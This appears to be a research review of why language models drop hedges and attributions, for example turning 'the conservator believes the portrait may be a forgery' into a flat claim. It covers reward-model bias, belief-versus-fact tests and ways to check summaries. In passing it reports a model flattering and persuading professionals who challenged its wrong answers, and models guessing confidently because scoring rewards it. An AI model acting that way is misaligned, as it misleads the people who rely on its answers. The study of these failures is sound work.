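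*Consistent but Miscalibrated* reports a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models use few hedges because they favour helpfulness and decisiveness. The type of text also matters, since an essay on a disputed question gives a model more occasion to express doubt than a short factual question does.

There are reasons for some caution about Bakhshi's numbers. A model labelled the markers, and he didn't formally check its labels against human annotators' labels. The boundary between the categories is also debatable, since the answer to a question about causation sometimes does depend on the definition. The models' prompts included an instruction to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which the human writers didn't get. Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have encouraged hesitancy of that kind.

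### What confident wording does to readers

Wording that doesn't match a model's accuracy does harm only if readers act on it, and there is evidence that they do. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations' wording to reflect the models' internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

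That remedy suits questions that ask for the model's own answer. In a summary, it would cause the problem it is meant to solve by replacing the engineer's "may" with the model's own confidence about the bridge.

Readers also seem to appreciate well-chosen hedges. In *MetaFaith*'s human evaluation, people preferred answers produced with its prompts 83% of the time over answers produced with a simple request to express uncertainty. Both sets came from models told to express uncertainty, so this doesn't show that people prefer hedged answers to confident ones. It also doesn't show that they would rely on the answers more sensibly.

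Questioning a confident answer may not help. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, a Harvard study found that the more professionals at the Boston Consulting Group challenged answers they thought were wrong, the more the model tried to persuade them, including by flattery. A user who asks "Are you sure?" could therefore come away more convinced of a wrong answer.

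## Why markers get lost: the competing explanations

This invented news item is a single sentence.

> The museum's conservator believes the portrait may be a forgery.

Suppose a model summarises "The conservator believes the portrait may be a forgery" as "The portrait is a forgery." The summary drops the conservator, "believes" and "may". Researchers have suggested several causes for such errors. The model may be unable to distinguish what people believe from what is true. Training may have taught it claims without their labels, or rewarded it for sounding sure. It may be imitating newspapers, saving words, or strengthening a claim it already treats as true. Several of these explanations could be correct at once, but they predict different errors, so the evidence can rule some of them out for particular kinds of text.

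### Telling a belief from a fact

If models can't separate what somebody believes from what is true, they should make mistakes whenever the two differ. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In one task the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

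The models did much better with other people's beliefs than with the user's. According to Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When asked what "Mary believes", their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones, compared with 15.5% lower for older models. Summaries mostly report the views of people other than the user, so if a newer model drops the attribution to the conservator, the cause is probably not trouble acknowledging false beliefs.

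The mistake also differs from attribution loss. When a user stated a false belief, the models tended to correct it instead of acknowledging that the user held it. A summariser with this habit might contradict the conservator, or drop her name from claims it treats as true, but the habit would not lead it to endorse claims it treats as false.

### Answering a different question

The size of the KaBLE failure depends on the wording. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) asked 10 openly available models the same question using 18 different phrases. Average accuracy was 50 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I vaguely remember" and 28 points lower after "I believe", but 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt".

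That reversal may occur because models check whether X is true instead of answering the question, which Nguyen and Salim call task confusion. A model that does this will tend to answer "No" when the user believes something false or doubts something true. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43% of the traces mainly checked the claim. Those traces led to the right answer for 25% of false claims, compared with 76% for the other traces.

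The researchers then added an instruction either requiring or forbidding fact-checking. The table shows accuracy on false claims, averaged over the ten models.

| How the user expressed the belief | No instruction | Told to fact-check | Told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
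| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

A single instruction could hardly have helped this much if the models were unable to do the task. But the right answer is always "Yes", so an instruction that only made the models more agreeable would also raise the scores.

Nguyen and Salim guarded against that problem in a further experiment, which reduced a model's attention to the words of the claim while it was answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. The model still correctly rejected 80% of false claims of the same kind when asked whether they were true, down from 83%, so it had not just started agreeing with everything. The other nine models showed smaller or mixed effects, or none.

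Task confusion could cause a model to drop attribution if a user asks what a conservator thinks about a portrait and the model instead answers whether the portrait is fake. But a request for a summary doesn't end with a question about one claim, and these experiments didn't include summaries.

### Whether hearsay counts for less

Another test is whether attribution changes what a model concludes. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) wrote nearly 66,000 false statements in 19 styles, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London." They then asked models about the same facts. A model that now answers "London" has treated the brother's belief as true.

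Averaged over 16 models, reports of somebody's belief and weak wording such as "might" were among the least persuasive styles. Appeals to an authority were among the most persuasive. Models are therefore somewhat sensitive to who holds a claim and how firmly. But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were also unusually persuasive, though they offer no evidence. Vague hearsay ("I've heard that") was not significantly more or less persuasive than the average style.

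*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measures how far models discount hearsay. Each item describes a situation, adds one piece of information and asks how likely some statement is. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Each item introduces the new information either as "something else you learned" or with the words "Someone said that".

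In 13 of the 15 configurations tested, hearsay moved the model's estimate significantly less in the right direction. The table shows the average movement for six of them, in percentage points. Some figures are calculated from the paper's separate averages for information that supports a conclusion and information that weakens it.

| Model | "Something else you learned" | "Someone said that" | Share of movement kept |
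|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 24.2 | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 79% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 76% |

An anonymous report therefore had at least three quarters of the effect of a stated fact. This may be too much, but Jhang has no human answers to compare it with, and people also take most casual remarks at face value.

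The uneven pattern is more worrying than the size of the discount. With hearsay, the share of estimates that moved in the wrong direction rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2. OLMo-2 also discounted only hearsay that supported a conclusion, when a sensible discount would apply to hearsay against it too. Supporting hearsay moved its estimates 4.7 points, compared with 14.4 for a stated fact, while opposing hearsay moved them as much as a stated fact did.

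Jhang also cites a study by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred institutional sources to individuals and social media, but reversed that preference when the less credible source repeated its claim several times. David made a similar mistake about Alice when he counted Eve's word twice.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that markers get lost because of a general inability to distinguish claims from facts. The models do make the distinction, but inconsistently, and whether they do depends heavily on how the prompt is worded.

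### Learning a claim without its warning

All those experiments put the marker in the prompt. Another explanation is that models lose markers from the training data. If a model learns a claim but not the words that qualify it, it will later state the claim from memory without those words.

Mayne and colleagues tested this in *Negation Neglect* (2026) by fine-tuning models on documents that described a claim and also warned that it was false. The models treated such claims as true 2.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 88.6% of the time afterwards. With the same kind of documents but no warnings, the rate rose to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

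Yet the same models recognised that the claims were false when the documents were in the prompt. They could understand the warnings, but training on them did not have the same effect.

This matters most when a model answers from memory. A model summarising an article in its prompt can reuse the words "the conservator believes", but if it is asked about the portrait a year later, without the article, it has only what it learned in training. If training treats "the conservator believes" as it treated the warnings, the model will answer that the portrait is a forgery, and it won't be able to reread the article to recover the conservator's name. Instructions to keep attributions would therefore help only with the summary.

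Extending this finding from warnings to attributions is still an inference, because training might handle the two differently. A warning that a claim is false contradicts it, while "the conservator believes" leaves it open. Fine-tuning also concentrates on a small set of claims. In a model's original training, a claim about a well-known portrait would appear alongside denials, corrections and later reports, which might limit the effect. There may be few such documents about an obscure person or company. Martin Bernklau, the court reporter whom Copilot accused of crimes he had covered, may be an example, since most of the training documents with his name in them would have been his own reports.

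### What raters and reward models prefer

Training on people's preferences usually relies on a reward model, a second model that learns from raters' choices how to score answers. If raters dislike hedges, the reward model will score hedged answers lower, and the language model trained on those scores will produce fewer of them.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found evidence at each of these steps. It compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty. After preference training, models used more expressions of certainty. A GPT-3 version that had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training still used more expressions of uncertainty, which suggests that preference training caused the change.

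The same paper also tested an openly available reward model on questions about capital cities, with replies worded in different ways. Plain statements with no marker, such as "The answer is", scored highest, with an average of 4.03. Confident openings such as "I'm certain" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86.

Human raters showed the same tendency, but weakly. In the data used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. People may also have rejected hedged answers because those answers were worse, since writers hedge more when they know less.

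*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids that problem by adding an expression of uncertainty to answers already known to be right or wrong. An unbiased reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last. Instead, all the reward models tested significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it out by 22.6% on average. Because only the hedge differs between the answers compared, the penalty must come from the hedge.

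This makes preference training a good explanation for missing hedges in a model's own answers. Those omissions mislead people. In a trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. So a model that learns to leave out "I think" will sound sure to its users even if it never adds "certainly".

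The evidence that preference training is a cause is weaker for summaries and rewrites. A reward model might penalise a hedge on the model's own answer, such as "I think the capital is Ngerulmud", but accept a hedge on somebody else's claim, such as "the conservator believes the portrait may be a forgery". Belem and colleagues mention preference training as a possible cause of the distortion they measured, but they did not compare models before and after it.

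Some results are also hard to explain by a simple preference for confidence. When GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as news, it weakened twice as many as it strengthened, and models' essays contained more empty hesitation than people's. A preference for plain wording could explain some of the weakening, because it would remove "clearly" as well as "may". But the most certain findings in Belem and colleagues' ranking are mostly direct reports of observations or measurements, which contain few boosters to remove, and models still weakened many of them.

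### Marks for guessing

Developers also train and compare models on questions with known answers. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued that the usual scoring of these tests rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If *p* is the chance of being right and λ is the number of points lost for a wrong answer, the average score for answering is:

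*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested whether models make this adjustment. It told 11 leading models the penalty, allowed them to decline and asked them to maximise their score on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The models hardly ever declined, whatever the penalty. As it rose, their expected scores soon fell below zero, the score for declining every question. Explaining the incentive in the prompt did not undo the habit, as one would expect if training had instilled it. The result doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

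This argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but it explains lost hedges less well. A grader who checks only whether the date is correct will give "probably 1816" the same mark as "1816", so the test favours neither wording. The penalty reward models give to hedging is a more direct cause.

An expert quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* connects Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing to the KaBLE results. The connection seems doubtful because the user in KaBLE has just stated the belief, so a model can answer correctly from the question alone and gains nothing by guessing. Task confusion explains the errors better.

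### Newspaper habits

Science reporters often strengthen the claims they report, and a model trained on their articles may do the same when asked to write like them. If this explanation is right, models should strengthen claims more in news than in other kinds of writing.

Belem and colleagues found that inflation and deflation of certainty were nearly balanced in paraphrases of scientific findings, but inflation was clearly more common in news rewrites. Claude and Gemini also used openings typical of science journalism, such as "Scientists have", followed by strong verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept phrases such as "We find" and distorted certainty least. On an automatic similarity measure, the news versions were about as close in meaning to their sources as the paraphrases were, so the extra distortion doesn't seem to come from drifting off the subject.

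But the models distorted more findings than human journalists did, though the comparison is rough. They may have copied an exaggerated version of the genre, as a person asked to "write like a journalist" might.

Belem and colleagues point out that academic authors hedge by convention, and that radiologists have standard ways to express degrees of doubt. If models followed the conventions of each genre, they should preserve hedges in both. But when they paraphrased or summarised whole abstracts in an academic tone, they strengthened claims far more often than they weakened them. When they repeatedly paraphrased X-ray sentences, more and more of the sentences also became firmer.

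Genre is therefore a reasonable explanation for the additional inflation in news, but something else must be strengthening claims in academic and medical text.

### Fewer words

Cutting markers saves words. "The portrait is a forgery" is half the length of the conservator's sentence and contains its most striking information. If shortening is the cause, shorter outputs should be more inflated, and the inflation should disappear when the output is as long as the source.

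Length does not fully explain the inflation. Belem and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of length from those of the task, the model and how closely the output matched the source in meaning. Shorter outputs were more likely to be inflated, but news rewriting still increased inflation after this adjustment. Inflation also occurred in rewrites almost exactly as long as their sources.

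These results don't show that models cut markers more readily than other words. If a summary keeps half of a document's words and half of its hedges, it has lost both at the same rate. To show that the model cut hedges more readily, researchers would have to exclude hedges attached to claims the summary left out, then find that more than half of the remaining hedges had disappeared.

Shortening is also a plausible cause of attribution loss, since repeating "the regulator said" takes up space, but this explanation is largely untested. Smoothing seems to have little to do with saving space, since Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports in Singha Roy and colleagues' comparison and smoothed the most.

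### Agreement with the claim

A model might strengthen claims it rates as likely and weaken those it rates as unlikely. It would then change "may be a forgery" to "is a forgery" because it rates the portrait as likely to be forged.

Belem and colleagues used the scientific findings to test whether agreement drives the distortion. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed a claim and how certain it was, and combined the answers into one score. If agreement matters, the claims a model supports most should also be the ones it strengthens most. The correlation (Kendall's tau) was about −0.1, which is close to zero and, if anything, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

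This is good evidence against a strong version of the explanation, but a model's reported view of a claim may differ from the internal confidence that other methods would estimate. The claims were also published research findings, so the models probably firmly rejected few of them. Obvious falsehoods would make a better test. KaBLE includes many plainly false claims, and whether a claim was true had a large effect on the models' answers, but the models were answering questions about beliefs, not rewriting text.

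A model's training data probably includes many general statements about exercise or diet, so the model may replace a hedged sentence with a familiar, firmer one whether or not it "agrees" with the claim. The data can't include many descriptions of a particular patient's X-ray, which Belem and colleagues offer as a possible reason for the lower distortion rates in X-ray reports. The correlation with agreement doesn't test this familiarity explanation.

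### Which cause fits which error

No single explanation covers all the distortions. The table pairs each with the cause that the evidence supports best.

| Distortion | Best-supported cause | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution loss in answers from memory | Training keeps the claim and loses its label | The experiment used warnings that a claim was false |
| Attribution loss in summaries | None clearly; task confusion and shortening are candidates | Researchers have mostly studied hedges or direct questions about beliefs |
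| Missing hedges in a model's own answers | Reward models that penalise hedges | The size of the effect in current models |
| Inflation in news rewrites | Genre, with some help from shortening | Models exceed the human rate |
| Inflation in other rewrites | Preference training or familiar phrasing | No comparison of one model before and after preference training |
| Deflation | None | Most explanations predict only inflation |
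| Smoothing | Conclusions drawn from pages the agent didn't open | Reading the pages helps but doesn't cure it |

The table leaves out misattribution because most of these explanations concern whether a marker is kept, not whether it stays with the right person. When answering from memory, a model may link names to events that often appear near them. When writing a long report, it may lose track of which page a fact came from.

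A simple experiment could test whether preference training encourages attribution loss. Researchers would have a reward model score two summaries of the news item about the charity, identical except that one begins "A former bookkeeper alleges that". Because the shorter summary might score higher on length alone, a third version could replace that opening with an equally long phrase about something harmless, such as the date of the trustees' meeting. If the third version scored higher than the attributed one, developers would have a specific fault to correct. If it scored lower, something other than preference training would have to be causing the loss.

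Separating the causes of inflation needs a larger experiment that compares versions of one model saved at each stage of its training. Each version would rewrite the same hedged findings as news and as academic prose, at the original length. Half of the findings would be real and half would be invented, so that the invented ones could not have appeared in the training data.

- If preference training is responsible, inflation should jump after that stage, in both kinds of writing.
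- If the model learned it from journalism, it should already be present before that stage, and mainly in the news versions.
- If familiar phrasing is responsible, the real findings should become firmer and the invented ones should not.
- If shortening is the main cause, there should be little inflation at any stage.

The earliest version of the model would need a few sample rewrites to imitate, because a model trained only to predict text doesn't reliably follow instructions. Those samples would have to keep each claim exactly as certain as it was in the original, or the model would learn from them the distortion that the experiment is meant to detect.

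To test answers from memory, researchers could repeat the fine-tuning experiment with documents in which a named person makes an allegation that nobody confirms or denies, then ask the model about the event with and without a document in the prompt. If the model repeats the allegation both times but names the accuser only when it has the document, it retained the allegation from training but not its source.

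## Why ordinary fact-checks miss a lost marker, and what would catch it

Suppose a summary of the paint-factory story includes the sentence "Managers knew solvent was escaping." The story contains those exact words, but they follow "Lawyers for residents allege that". A check that only looks for the summary's content in the source may pass the sentence anyway.

An allegation restated as fact should fail a strict entailment check. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and "the lawyers allege that managers knew" doesn't entail "managers knew", because allegations can be false. In practice, though, most checks rely on a person or a model to judge whether the source "supports" a sentence, which is a looser standard than entailment.

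### The "according to" test

Many of these checks are based on a standard called "attributable to identified sources". Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* as a common way to judge whether a source supports a model's output. They use "attribution" to mean this support, not wording that names a speaker. A sentence *s* meets the standard for a source P if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to P, *s*".

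If a sentence depends on its context, annotators test the full meaning it has there. For example, if "He was 25 years old" answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album, they test "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released."

For the paint factory, the test sentence is "According to the news story, managers knew solvent was escaping." Some people would reject this because only the lawyers said so, while others would accept it because people often use "according to the story" for anything a story contains. The test makes the implicit "according to this article" explicit, but it gives annotators no rule for claims that the article attributes to someone else.

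The annotators' guidelines for answers and summaries have no rule for claims that a source only reports, but an output fails if it is misleadingly worded or leaves out important context. Annotators are also supposed to imagine that they wrote the source and consider whether they would accept the output as accurate. A journalist who had written "allege" would probably object to "Managers knew", so an annotator who applied this rule carefully would fail the sentence. The guidelines are much more explicit about small factual additions. In one example, an answer fails because it gives the opening date of the New York subway as "late 1904" when the source has only "1904".

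The annotators first read each output without its source and decided whether it was clear on its own. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial for keeping the annotators strict. But this stage was designed to catch problems such as unclear pronouns, so it would not flag "Managers knew solvent was escaping", which is clear without the source.

### How automatic checkers treat reported speech

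Human annotators are slow, so developers often use models instead, including natural language inference models, which are trained to decide whether one text entails another. Jhang describes a 2019 study by Ross and Pavlick that tested such models on 1,500 sentence pairs with 137 verbs. Both the people in the study and the language model BERT tended to infer that what came after the verb was true. A checker trained on human judgments could therefore learn to make the same inference.

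More recent systems still make this mistake. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that an inference model and a system built on a large language model both often treated reported speech and accusations as facts. In one example, Robin knows that Kai wants her to like an outfit, so she says she loves it. The text doesn't establish whether she does. The inference model could also treat an event someone anticipated as one that had happened. These findings come from a reading of common failures, so they don't show how often a checker would pass a sentence like "Managers knew".

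### Claims that lose their holder before the check

Many checkers split a text into small claims before checking it, and this step can delete the attribution. Singha Roy and colleagues do this deliberately in their smoothing study, telling the model to remove phrases such as "according to" and "studies show".

> According to lawyers for residents, managers knew solvent was escaping.
>
> Managers knew solvent was escaping.

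That instruction turns both into "Managers knew solvent was escaping." A judge given only this extracted claim can't distinguish the careful report from the careless one, however capable it is.

The instruction makes sense for measuring smoothing. The prompt also has the model save the exact passage that each claim came from, so another check could use the passage to identify who holds the claim.

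*CREDENCE* (2026) uses a prompt instructing the model to keep the reporting verb and never to turn a reported intention into an event. A program then looks for reporting verbs from a list of 27 words. It recognises only the forms on the list, and the paper notes that verbs such as "recanted" and "tweeted" are missing.

Splitting a text into separate claims can cause problems even if each claim is still attributed to whoever holds it. *CREDENCE* divides "A but B" into A and B, which removes the contrast between them. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries partly because two passages can each match the source but together convey something it doesn't contain.

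### Judges that mark down hedges

A developer can avoid splitting an answer by having a model score the whole answer, or choose the better of two. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested both methods. The judges were supposed to assess whether the content was correct, but all of them, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers with epistemic markers, most strongly when the markers expressed uncertainty.

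Researchers found the same preference in reward models. If a developer used such a judge to choose between "Lawyers allege that managers knew" and "Managers knew", it could pick the second, even though the first is faithful to the source. But the study tested judgments of correctness, not of faithfulness to a source, and a judge that can check the source might do better. Belem and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking their judge which of two texts was more certain, not which was better.

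### Lists of marker words

Counting marker words takes little effort, and the method is easy to understand. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, used it as one of several measures of whether models switch between reporting expert opinion and giving their own. They asked eight models about 104 topics and searched the answers for two fixed lists of English phrases: 15 first-person phrases, such as "I think", and 15 phrases for other people's views, such as "experts argue".

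The table shows how the second list would treat different versions of the accusation against the charity's treasurer.

| Sentence | Match on the list |
|---|---|
| Some argue that the treasurer forged two signatures. | "some argue" |
| A former bookkeeper alleges that the treasurer forged two signatures. | None |
| The treasurer is believed to have forged two signatures. | None |
| The treasurer forged two signatures. | None |

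The list covers an attribution to nobody in particular but not one to the bookkeeper. It also can't be used to distinguish the attribution to the bookkeeper from the blurred version or from the flat accusation. A longer list would help, but no list could include every job title and every way to avoid naming someone.

Liu and Ren's score is the number of first-person phrases divided by the total number of phrases from both lists. It is undefined for an answer that contains no phrases from either list, so they leave those answers out. A study of attribution loss that did the same would exclude many of the worst cases.

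A list of first-person phrases can miss many sentences that express a model's own position. When the researchers asked only for the model's "take" on a topic, most models used almost no such phrases. Yet two other models, which labelled every sentence, classed 27% to 48% of the sentences that counted as expressing the answering model's own position.

That labelling wouldn't detect attribution loss either. It has one category for the model's own views, one for filler and one for stated facts and other people's views, so "Managers knew" and "Lawyers allege that managers knew" could both go in the last category. Liu and Ren designed their measures for a different purpose. They also gave the phrase count the smallest weight in their overall score because it is easy to game.

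*FACTWASH* (2026) describes a program built to catch rewrites that present hearsay as fact. Its early faults show how fragile word matching can be. The program read cues from neighbouring sentences, so it could treat a "not" in one sentence as denying a claim in the next. It also blocked a stored note that contained "german media say" because its list had "says" but not "say".

On one test set, fixing both faults reduced the share of sound sentences that the program flagged from 65% to 37.5%. On real-world text, precision (the share of flags that were right) rose from 68% to 73%, while recall (the share of errors caught) stayed at 95%.

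*FACTWASH* also uses a language model to judge whether a sentence marks its claim as uncertain, second-hand or otherwise not established. The model must quote the words that serve as the marker, and the program checks that they appear in the sentence. The model can therefore find markers that aren't on any list, but it can't invent them.

### Labelling who holds each claim

Another approach is to label the holders directly. *FACTAPPEAL*, by Mor-Lan and colleagues, contains 3,226 sentences from English-language news articles published between 2020 and 2022. Annotators marked the exact words that state each factual claim and those that name its source. They also classified the sources by type, such as witnesses, officials, experts and news reports.

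One sentence can have several sources. In an example about a missing vessel, a crew member's brother spoke to a television channel, and the journalist learned of it from the Associated Press. The annotators labelled the brother as a witness and the agency as a news report. A checker that kept these labels separate could have caught Gemini treating a view as Wikipedia's own when Wikipedia had attributed it to "some media outlets".

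Two annotators independently labelled part of the collection. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82 overall, 0.88 for sources and 0.70 for claims that relied on a source. One of the harder parts of the task was deciding whether a writer was using someone as evidence or only reporting a remark, as in the sentence about Elon Musk and Mars.

The researchers then trained seven models to add the labels and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. The best model, Gemma 2 9B, averaged 0.73 across all the labels and scored 0.85 for claims that relied on a source. All seven were fairly small, so a larger model might do better.

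To find attribution loss, a program could label both the source and the summary, then look for claims that had a holder in the first but not in the second. This would have some gaps:

- The scheme covers only factual claims. It would ignore an opinion such as "The lanes are a waste of money", although opinions presented as facts were what the EBU's journalists looked for.
- Its labels record the source of a claim but not how firmly the source stated it.
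- It labels sentences one at a time. In the lapsed attribution about the treasurer, "She then deleted the emails about it" would probably count as a claim without a source.

### A four-part check of the solvent story

A more complete check would compare all four parts of every claim. Here is the original news item again, followed by an invented summary.

> The regulator thinks the plant may have released solvent into the creek during the March flood. Lawyers for residents allege that managers knew solvent was escaping. The company denies both claims.

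> The regulator thinks the plant released solvent into the creek. Managers knew solvent was escaping. The company denies that they knew about the leak.

A checker lists the holder, strength, scope and proposition of each claim in the source, including any parts that are only implied. The checker then does the same for the summary and compares each claim with its counterpart.

| Summary sentence | Holder | Strength | Scope | Proposition |
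|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator thinks the plant released solvent into the creek. | Same | Inflated ("may have" is missing) | The flood is missing | Same |
| Managers knew solvent was escaping. | Lost | Same | The implied flood is missing | Same |
| The company denies that they knew about the leak. | Same | Same | The implied flood is missing | Changed (takes the leak for granted) |

The summary has one failure each in holder, strength and proposition. It also has one failure in scope if we count only the flood it states, or three if we also count the floods it implies.

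The comparison also has to run from the source to the summary. The company denied both claims, but the summary mentions only its denial about the managers. A check that starts from the summary's sentences can't find the missing denial. Summaries have to leave things out, so a missing claim should count as a failure only if it disputes something the summary keeps.

The next table compares two simpler checks. The strict one passes a sentence only if the source entails it. The lenient one also passes a sentence if the source merely reports the claim.

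| Failure | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| "May have" is missing | Catches it | Depends on how it treats "may" |
| The lawyers are missing | Catches it | Misses it |
| The flood is missing | Misses it | Misses it |
| "The leak" is taken for granted | Catches it only if it tests presuppositions | Probably misses it |
| The denial of the release is missing | Misses it | Misses it |

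The strict check misses the omission of the flood because "the plant released solvent" follows from "the plant released solvent during a flood". It would catch some other kinds of scope expansion, such as "the spray reduces hay fever symptoms", which doesn't follow from a trial in adults with a grass pollen allergy.

Even when the strict check catches a failure, it shows only that the source doesn't support the sentence. The result would be the same if the summary had invented a fire at the plant. The four-part check shows what needs repair. An editor can fix the second sentence by restoring "Lawyers for residents allege that", but would have to delete an invented fire.

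### What the check costs

Rashkin and colleagues report that trained annotators took an average of 264 seconds per summary by the end of the project. Five people judged each one, so a single summary took about 22 minutes of work. Each annotator answered at most two yes-or-no questions per summary. The four-part check would probably take longer, because it requires 12 comparisons for the three sentences above, plus the search for missing claims.

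A model could do the work much more cheaply, but each extra comparison raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of the 12 comparisons wrongly reported a failure 5% of the time, and these errors were independent, 46% of faithful summaries would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²).

Training a checker to name specific errors can make this worse. *SEVA* (2026) describes a checker that labels the type of each error. In one example, the source described a regulation with "the goal of lowering greenhouse gas output", and the claim was that a policy was meant "to reduce emissions". The reference answer accepted the claim as a fair paraphrase, but the checker labeled it scope inflation because "emissions" is the broader word. *SEVA* explains that training rewarded the checker more for naming an error than for passing a claim, so it tended to label unclear cases as errors.

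Running the full check only on claims that the source text attributes to somebody would save work. In *FACTAPPEAL*, unattributed factual statements were nearly twice as common as attributed ones, so this would exclude well over half of the statements in ordinary news. However, it would miss hedges that journalists use in their own voice.

### Where annotators would disagree

Annotators would probably agree more often about who holds a claim than about how strongly it is stated. In Mor-Lan and colleagues' study, annotators mostly agreed about sources, while people in Belem and colleagues' study often disagreed about which of two texts was more certain. The two studies used different measures and tasks, however.

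Careful annotators could disagree about several points in the solvent example. One might mark the implied flood as missing from all three sentences, while another might count it once because the summary needs only one correction. They could also disagree about "the leak", because the lawyers' "knew" already presupposes the escape. One could argue that the summary added nothing new, and another that its writer adopted the lawyers' presupposition.

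"Allege" causes a similar problem. If a summary changed "Lawyers allege that managers knew" to "Lawyers say that managers knew", an annotator who takes strength to mean how certain the lawyers are would see no change, because the lawyers are equally certain in both versions. An annotator who reads "allege" as a warning that proof is lacking would mark the summary as inflated. Guidelines could settle this by asking annotators to record the speaker's certainty separately from the writer's warning, but that would add a fifth comparison for every sentence.
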